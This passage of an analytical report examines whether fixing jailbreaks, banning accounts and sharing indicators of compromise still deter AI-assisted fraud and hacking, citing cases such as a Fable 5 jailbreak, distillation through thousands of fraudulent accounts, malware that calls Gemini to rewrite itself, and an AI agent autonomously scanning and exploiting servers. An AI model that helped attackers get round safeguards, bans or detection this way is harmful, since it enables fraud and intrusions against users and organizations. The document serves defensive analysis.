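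Those cybersecurity filters don't cover fraud and scams that don't involve malware, though other filters may cover some of them. The many hours experts need to find a jailbreak for biological weapons therefore tell us little about how long a fraudster would need. If a fraudster can find a new jailbreak in ten minutes, fixing the old one barely slows them down.

### Fixing one jailbreak in Fable 5

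In June 2026, a single jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The company had released the model on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

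Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than before.

The fix may have barely hindered attackers. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker who lost the jailbreak could have used one of those models instead, and the shutdown and extra refusals mostly hurt honest users. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, described the severity as contested.

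People also disagree about whether other jailbreaks of Fable 5 were real. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that somebody got past the model's restrictions on cyberattacks almost immediately. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded to one researcher's claim by saying that getting past the model's own refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers, and that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. That could happen because the system passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which may answer them.

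These disputes are hard to settle without an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, no matter how well it works.

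Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Jailbreaks can therefore lose their value without being fixed, as other tools become able to do what the jailbroken model does.

### Does automation cancel the gains?

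The AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that automated search can now produce new jailbreaks, including universal ones against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs are therefore a less reliable guide to how hard it is to replace a fixed jailbreak than they were in 2025. An attacker who can leave part of the search to a computer may care more about the cost of running the search and the chance of getting caught.

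Some of the gains remain, though. Cunningham and colleagues say the experts who found universal jailbreaks for one of Anthropic's newer systems still needed substantial effort, even with automated tools.

Searching for a jailbreak also exposes the attacker. Anthropic's testers, who had free access and an invitation to keep trying, made 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk jailbreak in the final system. A criminal who made even a small fraction of that number would give the company many chances to notice the attack, close the accounts and train its filters on the failed prompts. An attacker who needed few attempts, or who could practice on another model first, would avoid much of this risk.

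Defenders can automate too. In Peng and colleagues' study, a language model turned each captured jailbreak into a thousand training examples. If an attacker's search mostly produces variations on one trick, the company may be able to block them all with one fix. Automation helps the attacker more if it keeps finding unrelated tricks, since each would need its own fix. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues tested a long contest in which both sides were automated and kept responding to each other, so their results don't show which side would win.

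### Holding back a model until the filters improve

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

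Five months earlier, Anthropic had objected to withdrawing Fable 5 over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that such a standard would stop all the leading companies from releasing new models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It also said that perfect resistance was not currently possible and that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The two positions are compatible, because a company can accept that some jailbreaks will get through and still decide that its filters are too weak for a particular model.

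The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't think it can safely release its next models and then fix jailbreaks as they appear. The same jailbreak is more useful to an attacker on a more capable model, so the effort of finding a new one after each fix may no longer deter misuse, even if it did for the last model. More capable models aren't much harder to jailbreak by default, so the company has to build stronger filters each time. Fixing jailbreaks after release is also riskier when an attacker could do serious harm before the company responds.

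Waiting gives Anthropic time to find and fix jailbreaks before attackers can use them, but it protects only Anthropic's models. If one company's model takes five hours to jailbreak and a rival's takes 30 minutes, an attacker will choose the rival's model unless the first is worth the extra work.

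## Do account bans work when new accounts are cheap?

An AI company can close an attacker's account once it notices the misuse, but the attacker can easily buy another. In the first three months of 2026, Kasada (2026), which sells bot protection, counted 13.2 million sales on criminal marketplaces of accounts advertised as verified. The accounts were for all kinds of websites and sold for a total of $24.6 million, or about $1.86 each. At that price, a ban costs the attacker very little unless it comes quickly.

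### The arithmetic of a ban

As with a jailbreak, the attacker loses money if the account costs more than it earns before the company blocks it. If the account costs c and earns v a day, the attacker loses money when the company blocks it in less than c/v days.

Suppose a fraudster buys 100 accounts at $1.86 each for a 30-day scam. Each account earns $1 a day (an invented figure) until the company bans it. The table compares four things the company might do.

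| Company's response | Earnings from 100 accounts | Profit after paying $186 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans half after ten days, misses the rest | $2,000 | $1,814 |
| Bans all after ten days | $1,000 | $814 |
| Bans half after one day, misses the rest | $1,550 | $1,364 |
| Bans all after one day | $100 | −$86 |

If the company bans all the accounts instead of half of them after ten days, it doubles its number of bans, but the fraudster still makes $814. The company can then make the scam unprofitable only by acting sooner. But even if it bans accounts after one day, it must catch just over 97% of them to make the fraudster lose money.

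### What fake accounts cost

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account, and sellers filled 90% of orders within three days. Twitter eventually detected only 8% of the accounts the researchers left idle.

The researchers then helped Twitter carry out a mass ban. They built a program that recognized the sellers' habits, such as how they made up user names and how fast their software filled in the sign-up form. Twitter suspended several million accounts, an estimated 95% of those the sellers had registered. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more, and 90% had already stopped working when they arrived. Two weeks later, the share of new purchases that didn't work had fallen to 54%.

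Advertised prices hardly changed. But if a seller refused to replace banned accounts, the buyer would have paid ten times as much for each working account at first, and about twice as much two weeks later. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption required making registration more expensive and catching fake accounts at sign-up, before anyone could profit from them.

Fake accounts were still cheap in 2025. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) compared their prices on seven platforms. They also bought likes, comments and other engagement, identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered it, and checked five weeks later how many were gone. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, based on their figures, of the price per account that survived five weeks.

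| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,800 |

The average removal rate rose from 13% in 2024 to 50.4%, but the accounts that survive are still cheap on most platforms. Even on X, which removed more than four-fifths of the accounts, each remaining account would cost only about seven cents.

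VKontakte, a Russian social network, is the exception. It lets people register only through its mobile app, and the researchers couldn't automate registration there in their test. Even there, about 70% of the fake engagement was still online after four weeks, some of it from accounts that VKontakte had already deleted. The buyers kept much of what they had paid for, so the bans mostly hurt the sellers, who had to replace the accounts.

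### Phone numbers, cards and time

Much of an account's price comes from the phone number. Most platforms text a code to new users, and sellers get around this with banks of SIM cards or virtual numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what sellers charge to pass this check. Over a year, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo ID. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

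Prices also vary by platform, from about $0.08 for Meta to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show which country their phone number comes from, so someone trying to influence a country's election needs numbers from that country. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp.

The cheapest phone numbers often fail verification. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller's numbers and over 90% with another's. They attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognize and block. Google had a similar experience a decade earlier. *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues, 2014) found that the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell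 by 30–40% while sellers were using free internet phone numbers, until Google penalized the carriers they used most.

AI can do little to lower the price of a SIM card. It helps more with the rest of sign-up, but much of that was already cheap. According to the slides for the 2014 study *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, human workers solved a thousand CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for 70 cents. AI that solved them for free would save less than a tenth of a cent per account.

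AI's bigger effect is probably to reduce the skill needed to create fake accounts. Kasada saw a surge of novices who credited AI coding tools with helping them build bots, some supposedly in under an hour. More people can now run their own sign-up software instead of buying accounts. AI can also write profiles and posts that make a fake account look human, which may delay detection and so increase what each account earns.

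Convincing identities and payment cards are still expensive. One seller that Kasada tracks charges around $200 for an invented Canadian identity with a social insurance number, an account at a credit-checking service and a credit card application. For another $200, the buyer gets postal verification, a physical bank card and a SIM card. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found some Google Ads accounts with a trusted record selling for up to €300. If the fraudster in the earlier example needed a $200 account to earn the same $1 a day, they would lose money even if the ban took six months. These prices are one reason to consider identity checks, although honest users have to go through them too.

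Older accounts are also worth more, because Twitter required stronger evidence before it suspended them. The sellers in the 2013 study held their accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one seller held them for almost a year. AI can't make an account age faster, but a seller can register thousands and wait at almost no cost.

Sellers offer the same services for accounts at AI companies. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which these sellers offer phone verification. On the marketplaces that Kasada monitors, sales of paid AI accounts rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 within three months. A few new bulk buyers could explain the jump, but it suggests that they can find enough accounts.

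### Thousands of accounts at once

The best-documented use of fake accounts against an AI company was to copy its model through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms, and it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

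Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges. At Kasada's average price, all 24,000 accounts would have cost about $45,000, or less than a third of a cent per exchange, plus whatever the companies paid to use the model. That is trivial compared with the cost of developing a leading AI model.

The companies got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. A reseller like this spreads the cost of lost accounts over all its paying customers, so the customer whose requests led to a ban may not notice.

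Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress the scale of the problem. But it describes its evidence, which includes shared payment methods, matching IP addresses and request metadata.

The bans and publicity don't seem to have ended the practice. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed one campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, more than nine times the total it had reported in February. Moonshot and DeepSeek were among the seven, so the first round of bans had not kept them out, unless the new accusations concerned older activity.

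Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government has the tools to act against resellers. This could work better than banning their accounts one at a time, because resellers are harder to replace than accounts.

### Free trials and stolen keys

Some attackers routinely replace banned accounts with new, bought or stolen ones, a practice called account cycling. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6201, a group it links to China, try to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly also handles the CAPTCHA and the text-message code.

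Google says attackers use such methods to run their operations on free trials. If a trial is worth more than the phone number needed to get it costs, the attacker profits from every sign-up, no matter how quickly the trial ends. A company that offers generous trials may therefore be funding the misuse of its own service.

Another group that Google links to China, UNC5673, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling lets an attacker keep working after losing one account, and each company sees only part of the activity. Google suggests that AI companies look for network traces of these pooling tools, which might let them find many of the accounts at once.

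Some attackers also design their malware to keep working after a ban. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, uses Gemini to work out where to tap and swipe on a victim's phone. Its operators can send it a new Gemini access key while it is running, so they don't have to infect the phone again if Google disables the old one.

Attackers who steal API keys don't need to register accounts. An API key lets software use an AI model and charges the use to the key owner's account. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes Bissa Scanner, a hacking operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. The operation collected the configuration files in which developers often store their keys, and specifically looked for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI services.

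A stolen key is harder to deal with than a fake account because its owner is a real customer. The misuse appears under the customer's name, mixed with legitimate work, and the customer loses service if the company disables the key. An attacker with hundreds of keys can switch to another. Check Point Research thinks the Bissa operators probably wanted the keys for later attacks but doesn't show that they had used them. Attackers also get these keys as a by-product of breaking into websites, so if exploits become easier to develop, access to AI could become easier to get.

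An intruder may not need many accounts anyway. Check Point describes one person who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The break-ins took 1,088 prompts to Claude, fewer than the combined total from two average accounts in the distillation campaigns. Bans that come early enough to thwart distillation may therefore come far too late to stop an intruder like this.

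### Switching to an open-weight model

A banned attacker can also switch to an open-weight model, in which case the ban costs them only the difference in income between the two models. Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example could earn 70 cents a day with a free open-weight model instead of $1 with the company's. An account with the company's model then adds only 30 cents a day, so it isn't worth $1.86 unless it lasts more than six days. The company could drive the fraudster away with fairly slow bans and consider that a success, while the scam continued at 70% of its former income.

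Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who, in spring 2026, had set up tools for using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The attacker used Claude Code only for tasks such as testing connections. There were signs that the attacker had used OpenAI's Codex to develop exploits, but no conversations survived on the server.

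The attacker used DeepSeek for automated attacks, running it through an open-source program called Hermes Agent. Given one initial task, DeepSeek searched for vulnerable servers, downloaded public exploits and tried them. When the first target program looked unpromising, it surveyed ten kinds of software and chose another. All of these attacks failed because the servers either required a login or lacked a setting the exploit needed. Working by hand, however, the attacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

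OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. OpenAI's defenses apparently worked as intended, but the attacker still had access to DeepSeek.

Unit 42 thinks Western companies' controls probably pushed the attacker toward the most permissive model. DeepSeek's price or its availability in China could also explain the choice. We also can't tell whether the switch put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the automated attacks failed due to how the targets were set up.

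The attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could have closed the account. But the attacker could then have continued with the same model on a rented server, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign also used a DeepSeek model.

Other attackers divide the work between models. EvilTokens, a service that helps criminals take over email accounts and write fraudulent messages, uses open-weight Llama models for the riskiest writing. Check Point reports that it uses an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails. Translation looks innocent, so OpenAI is less likely to notice.

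On the criminal forums that Check Point follows, some users prefer commercial models and say the models' restrictions are easy to remove, while others recommend running an open-weight model at home to avoid monitoring. Barry estimates that the best open-weight model is about half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking. If that gap persists, bans can still keep some attackers from using the most capable models for about that long.

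### What the company learns from a banned account

Bans can be useful even if the attacker comes back. Besides interrupting the attack, a large enough ban can disrupt the supply of new accounts. After Twitter's mass ban, one seller temporarily stopped offering Twitter accounts.

Detecting one account can also expose others. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronized patterns and shared payment methods, which helped link them. This makes cheap accounts less useful in bulk, because an attacker who wants a thousand accounts to fail separately needs a thousand different-looking payment methods and connections. The larger sellers in the 2013 study already took such precautions, with thousands of IP addresses available on a single day. Twitter detected far fewer of their accounts than of those from less careful small sellers.

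The accounts can also reveal who is behind them. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. It also shared technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and has since published a study of 832 banned accounts.

Gathering evidence can conflict with banning quickly. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so it could see MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the longer a provider watches an account, the more the attacker gets out of it.

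Companies also lose this evidence when attackers move to models they run themselves. Check Point says investigators discovered all the operations in its report through AI companies' monitoring or the attackers' own mistakes. Unit 42 learned of its attacker only because the AI agent accidentally put the attacker's whole working directory on the internet.

### Returning attackers and wrongful bans

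AI companies don't seem to publish how many banned users return. Anthropic's ban totals don't show this because they count accounts rather than people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to an earlier edition of the same page.

This nearly eightfold rise could come from more misuse, better detection or the same people returning more often. Faster bans could also raise the total. An attacker who always keeps one account running will lose three in 30 days if each lasts ten days, but 30 if each lasts one day. The total also includes people who did nothing harmful with the model, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists signing up from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. A more useful figure would be how long a banned group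 takes to resume work.

The evidence on wrongful bans is slightly better. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 out of 52,000, or 3.3%, according to figures quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans. People appealed about the same share of bans in both periods, so the rise may mean that Anthropic became less accurate or more willing to admit mistakes.

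The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of the total, but many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal. Attackers appeal too. After Twitter's mass ban, 93% of the requests to restore an account came from fraudulent accounts, so careless reviewers would give attackers another cheap way to replace banned accounts. Honest users are unlikely to buy a new account on a criminal marketplace, so a mistaken ban may well harm them more than a correct one harms an attacker.

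## Is it still worth sharing indicators of compromise?

Sharing lists of an attacker's files, servers and domain names is still worthwhile because many attackers reuse them. When they do, a list can protect everyone who receives it, whereas an AI company that bans an account protects only its own service. But some attackers were replacing their files and domains within a day long before AI could help them, and AI makes it easier for others to do the same.

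### From one victim to the next

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but typical attack. An employee opens a PDF attached to an email, and a hidden script downloads malware. The malware contacts the attacker's control server, scans the company's network, breaks into a database through a well-known flaw and sends out gigabytes of data. One security system flags the PDF, another flags the traffic to the control server, and a third records the scanning.

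The company's analysts then have to separate the attacker's traces, such as the PDF's hash and the server's address, from a mass of ordinary activity. They describe the attacker's methods in standard terms, remove anything that identifies the company or its staff, and convert the result into a format that other organizations' software can read, usually STIX. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps. The analysts upload their findings to a shared server, and another organization downloads them and adds the attacker's address to its firewall rules. If the same malware arrives there and tries to contact its control server, the firewall blocks the connection.

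Most of this work is still manual. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 people who do it regularly, and only three used language models. The researchers also tested three recent models, which picked out the attacker's traces better than fixed rules did. But the models found only a fraction of the indicators, so an analyst still has to check their work.

The value of sharing indicators depends heavily on how quickly other organizations can block them. Suppose an attacker uses one server against 100 organizations, ten a day. If the others block the server two days after the first attack, sharing protects 80 of them. If they take ten days, it protects none. It also protects none if they take two days but the attacker changes servers every day.

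In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured these delays with harmless files designed to look suspicious. Each file contacted a unique web address when it ran, so the researchers could see who had run it or passed it on. They sent the files to 30 security services. Two-thirds analyzed them, usually within half an hour, but only 17% shared what they found.

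All nine of the researchers' domains were eventually blocked or suspended. Five were first blocked within two days, some within an hour. The other four remained unblocked until the registrar suspended them, eight to eleven days later. Some of the delay may be deliberate, since a company that sells its findings can gain from withholding them for a while.

Attackers also try to keep their malware out of this system. Galloway and colleagues found 874 files, uploaded within 90 days, that contained the internet addresses of known analysis services. Malware can use these addresses to detect when somebody is studying it, and then do nothing suspicious.

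### How much do the feeds cover?

Organizations usually receive indicators in feeds, which are regularly updated lists from companies, volunteers or governments. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, and found little overlap. In four of the six categories of address feed, including spam and malware servers, over 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed.

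To estimate what the feeds missed, Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses that receives little legitimate traffic. In three months it recorded about 20.7 million addresses scanning the internet. Together, the feeds of scanners listed less than 2% of them, and about 10% of those that had scanned more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Most feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first saw it. Scanning is one of the least serious kinds of attack, though, so missing a scanner matters much less than missing a spy agency's control server.

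Expensive feeds don't seem to solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, on average only 2.5–4.0% of their indicators overlapped, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, one vendor listed it on average more than a month after the other, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 44 indicators.

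The overlap between two vendors' feeds gives a rough idea of how much each vendor sees. In one five-month comparison, the second vendor's feed contained 13% of the first's indicators, while the first's contained 1.3% of the second's. If the two found their indicators independently, this would suggest that the second vendor saw about 13% of all indicators and the first about 1%. Their true coverage may be higher, because they probably watch different customers, which would reduce the overlap.

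*The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 13,308 public reports from two decades, reached a similar conclusion. It found that vendors' reporting typically overlapped little. A few core providers could give a broad picture, and each additional source added less.

A feed that catches only a few percent of attacks can still be worth having if using it causes almost no extra work or disruption. The main problem is false alarms. Some of the feeds that Li and colleagues studied listed addresses belonging to Dropbox and GitHub, which many companies could not block without disrupting their own work. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that they worried more about wasting analysts' time than about missing attacks. One said a feed he paid for had "a negative value" because most of its alarms were false.

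### The Pyramid of Pain

Some indicators are much harder to replace than others. Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks them by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker. Bianco wrote it after Mandiant published a large set of indicators for APT1, a Chinese espionage group. He noticed that people mostly discussed the long list of domain names and paid little attention to the details on more than 40 of the group's tools.

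The table goes from the bottom of the pyramid to the top. The first three columns follow Bianco, and the last is an estimate of what AI changes.

| Level | What defenders look for | What the attacker must do if they block it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | One exact file | Change any part of the file | Very little, because this was already almost free |
| IP addresses | A server or relay | Move to another server or a proxy | Little, because somebody still has to supply the address |
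| Domain names | A name the attacker registered | Register and host a new name | Faster fake websites, but registration and hosting remain |
| Network and host artifacts | Telltale traces, such as an odd phrase in a web request | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it | Much faster fixes, once the attacker knows what to fix |
| Tools | A program, even in altered versions | Find or write another and learn to use it | Large savings in writing the new tool and learning to use it |
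| TTPs | A method, such as logging in with stolen password hashes | Learn a different method | Quick access to other known methods, as long as one works on the target |

Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* argues that AI is breaking the bottom of the pyramid, because attackers can now change files, addresses and domains faster than analysts can label them. These were already easy to change, so AI probably saves attackers more work on artifacts and tools, where Bianco thought defenders began to cause them real trouble. He called taking away a tool "a big win" because the attacker had to spend time on research, development and training. An attacker whose AI agent can write and operate a new tool may need very little time for any of these.

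Even the top level of Bianco's pyramid, attackers' methods, may be less secure than it was. Bianco thought attackers whose methods kept getting blocked might give up, because learning new ones takes so long. An AI agent already knows many methods, and the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied switched to a different kind of target on its own. Still, there are far fewer ways to steal a password than to write a program that steals one.

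### Short-lived files and domains before AI

Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours, and a count of over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. The public sources in their own study, which ran from 2014 to 2023, shared an average of 2,063 different items a day, so blocking files one by one already could not keep up.

Polymorphic malware rewrites its own code, so each copy can have a different hash while doing the same thing. It has existed for decades, and criminals can buy the technology on underground markets.

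Flashpoint's *The Pyramid of Pain and Cyber Threat Intelligence* notes that attackers automated domains as well. In one common method, the malware calculates a long list of new domain names from the date. The attacker uses the same formula to register one of those names in advance, then waits for the malware to try it. Defenders would have to block the whole list every day. But if they work out the formula, they can predict the names, so the formula is far more useful to share than any single domain.

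Much of what defenders shared in those years was what attackers could replace most easily. File signatures and web addresses made up over 90% of the data that Jin and colleagues collected. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect an attack automatically. Defenders did share web addresses quickly, about 72% of them no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used service for checking suspicious files. They shared file signatures much more slowly.

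### Malware that AI rewrites

Google Threat Intelligence Group has found several malware families that use AI to avoid detection. Two of them, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, contact Google's Gemini model while running. Google lists PROMPTFLUX as malware that modifies itself and HONESTCUE as malware that generates code designed to evade detection. It describes this use of AI as often experimental.

Suspected Russian attackers used the malware CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organizations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code, written by a model, that obscures what the malware does. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the model left comments explaining that certain blocks of code were unused. This padding changes the file's hash, but it is unusual enough that defenders can look for the padding itself.

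The operators of the Android malware PROMPTSPY can replace its Gemini keys and the servers it connects to. The new settings arrive through the existing control server, so the operators presumably have to send them before defenders cut that connection.

In a larger search for AI-assisted malware between February 2025 and February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf found 22,331 files with signs of AI use, such as tutorial-style comments or citation marks left over from a chatbot's web search. Antivirus programs that rely on known signatures detected nothing in 39% of the files when they were collected. The company could link only 1.4% to known groups.

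The 39% suggests that AI helps attackers produce files nobody has seen before, but Arctic Wolf gives no comparable figure for malware written without AI. Some of the files may also have gone undetected because they didn't work. One common mistake was trying to load Mimikatz, a password-stealing program for Windows, as if it were a Python library, which crashed the malware immediately.

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in data from its parent company's customers. Only 12 appeared on customers' computers, and the other 97% or so seem never to have reached a customer. Many were demonstrations by researchers or files companies had used to test their own defenses. Others just had the name of an AI product.

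That is reassuring about the period it covers, but the data on customers' computers ends in June 2025, so it can't show whether AI-written malware became more common over the following year, when the models improved greatly. It also covers only the customers of one company, which sells protection against malware.

Two of the cases show that sharing a hash helps when attackers reuse the same file. At least seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware, all built within six days, appeared on customers' computers. Blocking the first version's hash would not have stopped the others. By contrast, a fake recipe app reached more than 50 organizations as an identical file, so sharing its hash could have protected every organization after the first.

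Companies that sell security software can share this kind of indicator fastest. In the case of the recipe app, Palo Alto Networks' cloud service analyzed the file and sent its verdict to customers' computers. Virtualization Review describes a similar system, TITAN, which uses machine learning to identify malicious indicators and sends them to all users of Microsoft's Defender products. Neither system needs an analyst to write a report first.

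### Detecting what the malware does

Modern security software also watches what a program does, such as which files it opens and which other programs it interferes with. In Scholes (2026), *AI malware*, an article for the security company Expel, the researcher Marcus Hutchins argues that this is why AI-written malware isn't the threat that many people fear. The industry moved away from relying on signatures because attackers could easily evade them by changing a few bytes. If a program encrypts all of a victim's files, this kind of detection works the same however many times the program's code has changed.

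The FunkSec cases support him. Every version of the malware tried to disable Windows' built-in antivirus and delete the backup copies victims might use to recover their files, and Palo Alto's software raised an alert for every version that ran. Arctic Wolf tested some samples in a laboratory, and its own product blocked most of them before they could start. But Expel, Palo Alto and Arctic Wolf all sell this kind of detection, and successful attacks are less likely to appear in their data.

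Hutchins also tried writing malware with AI. When he acted as a novice, he usually got programs that didn't work, and when he acted as someone with moderate skill, he got common techniques that antivirus programs already recognized. These results date from April 2026 or earlier and may have soon become outdated, given that AI agents broke into hundreds of organizations in the PaperCut campaign that September. His argument about behavior is stronger because it doesn't depend on the models being bad at programming.

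Behavior can still be hard to recognize. An intruder who uses the victim's own administrative programs may look like an administrator. Some attacks don't run anything on the victim's computer. In one called ConsentFix, the victim signs in to a real Microsoft page and copies the resulting link into the attacker's website. The link contains a code that gives the attacker access to the victim's account. According to Virtualization Review, security software on the computer records only an ordinary visit to a website.

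Attackers can also test their malware before they use it. The AI-assisted samples Arctic Wolf found included tools by Turkish-speaking developers for evading antivirus programs and checking whether those programs detect a file. With AI, an attacker could repeat such tests until the malware's behavior also goes undetected, at least by security products the attacker can obtain.

### Servers and addresses

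AI can write a new program, but to get a new internet address, an attacker still has to rent a server, pay for a connection or hijack someone else's device. This has rarely been a great obstacle, since Bianco already thought that any reasonably advanced attacker could change addresses with little effort. But each new address takes some money or work, and attackers often economize by reusing old ones. The PaperCut attacker, for example, used the same address for weeks.

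More careful attackers pass their traffic through a relay network, a chain of rented or hijacked devices, so the victim sees only the address of the last one. Google found that APT27, a group it links to China, had used Gemini to speed up development of software probably meant to manage such a network. The software sent traffic through three devices in a row, whereas an ordinary VPN usually uses one. It supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices, which suggests the group wanted its traffic to appear to come from people's homes.

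If defenders block one of these addresses, the group can move to another device in the network. The block may also affect innocent people, because mobile phone companies often have many customers share an address. AI made the management software easier to write, but APT27 still needed the devices and SIM cards. Wider access to exploits may eventually reduce that need more than better management software does, since an attacker who can easily break into home routers doesn't have to rent anything.

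Some addresses stay in use for a long time, though it is hard to tell how many. In three of the malware feeds that Li and colleagues studied, over 40% of the indicators listed in 2018 had already been listed two years earlier. At least one of these feeds rarely removed anything, so some of the servers may have been harmless by 2018. Six of seven feeds tracking botnets (networks of hijacked computers) shared no addresses with their lists from two years earlier.

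### Searching for past intrusions

Switching to a new server, however cheap, doesn't remove the old server's address from a victim's logs; the attacker would have to break in and delete it. An organization that receives the old address can therefore search its logs for it and may discover an intruder who is still inside.

Delays also do less harm when defenders use indicators to investigate past attacks than when they use them to block new ones, as Bouwman and colleagues note. An indicator that arrives a month late can't block the first attack, but a month-old intrusion may still be worth finding. Hagen's figures suggest that some intruders go undetected for five months. Of the 14 people Bouwman and colleagues interviewed, four mentioned using paid intelligence to hunt for intruders, while 13 mentioned automatic detection.

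Searching old logs works only if an organization has kept them for long enough. If it deletes them after 90 days, a search for a newly published address that an attacker used last year will probably find nothing. Analysts also have to check the dates, because an address that belonged to an attacker in March may belong to a legitimate business by June. The same records can help investigators work out who was behind an attack.

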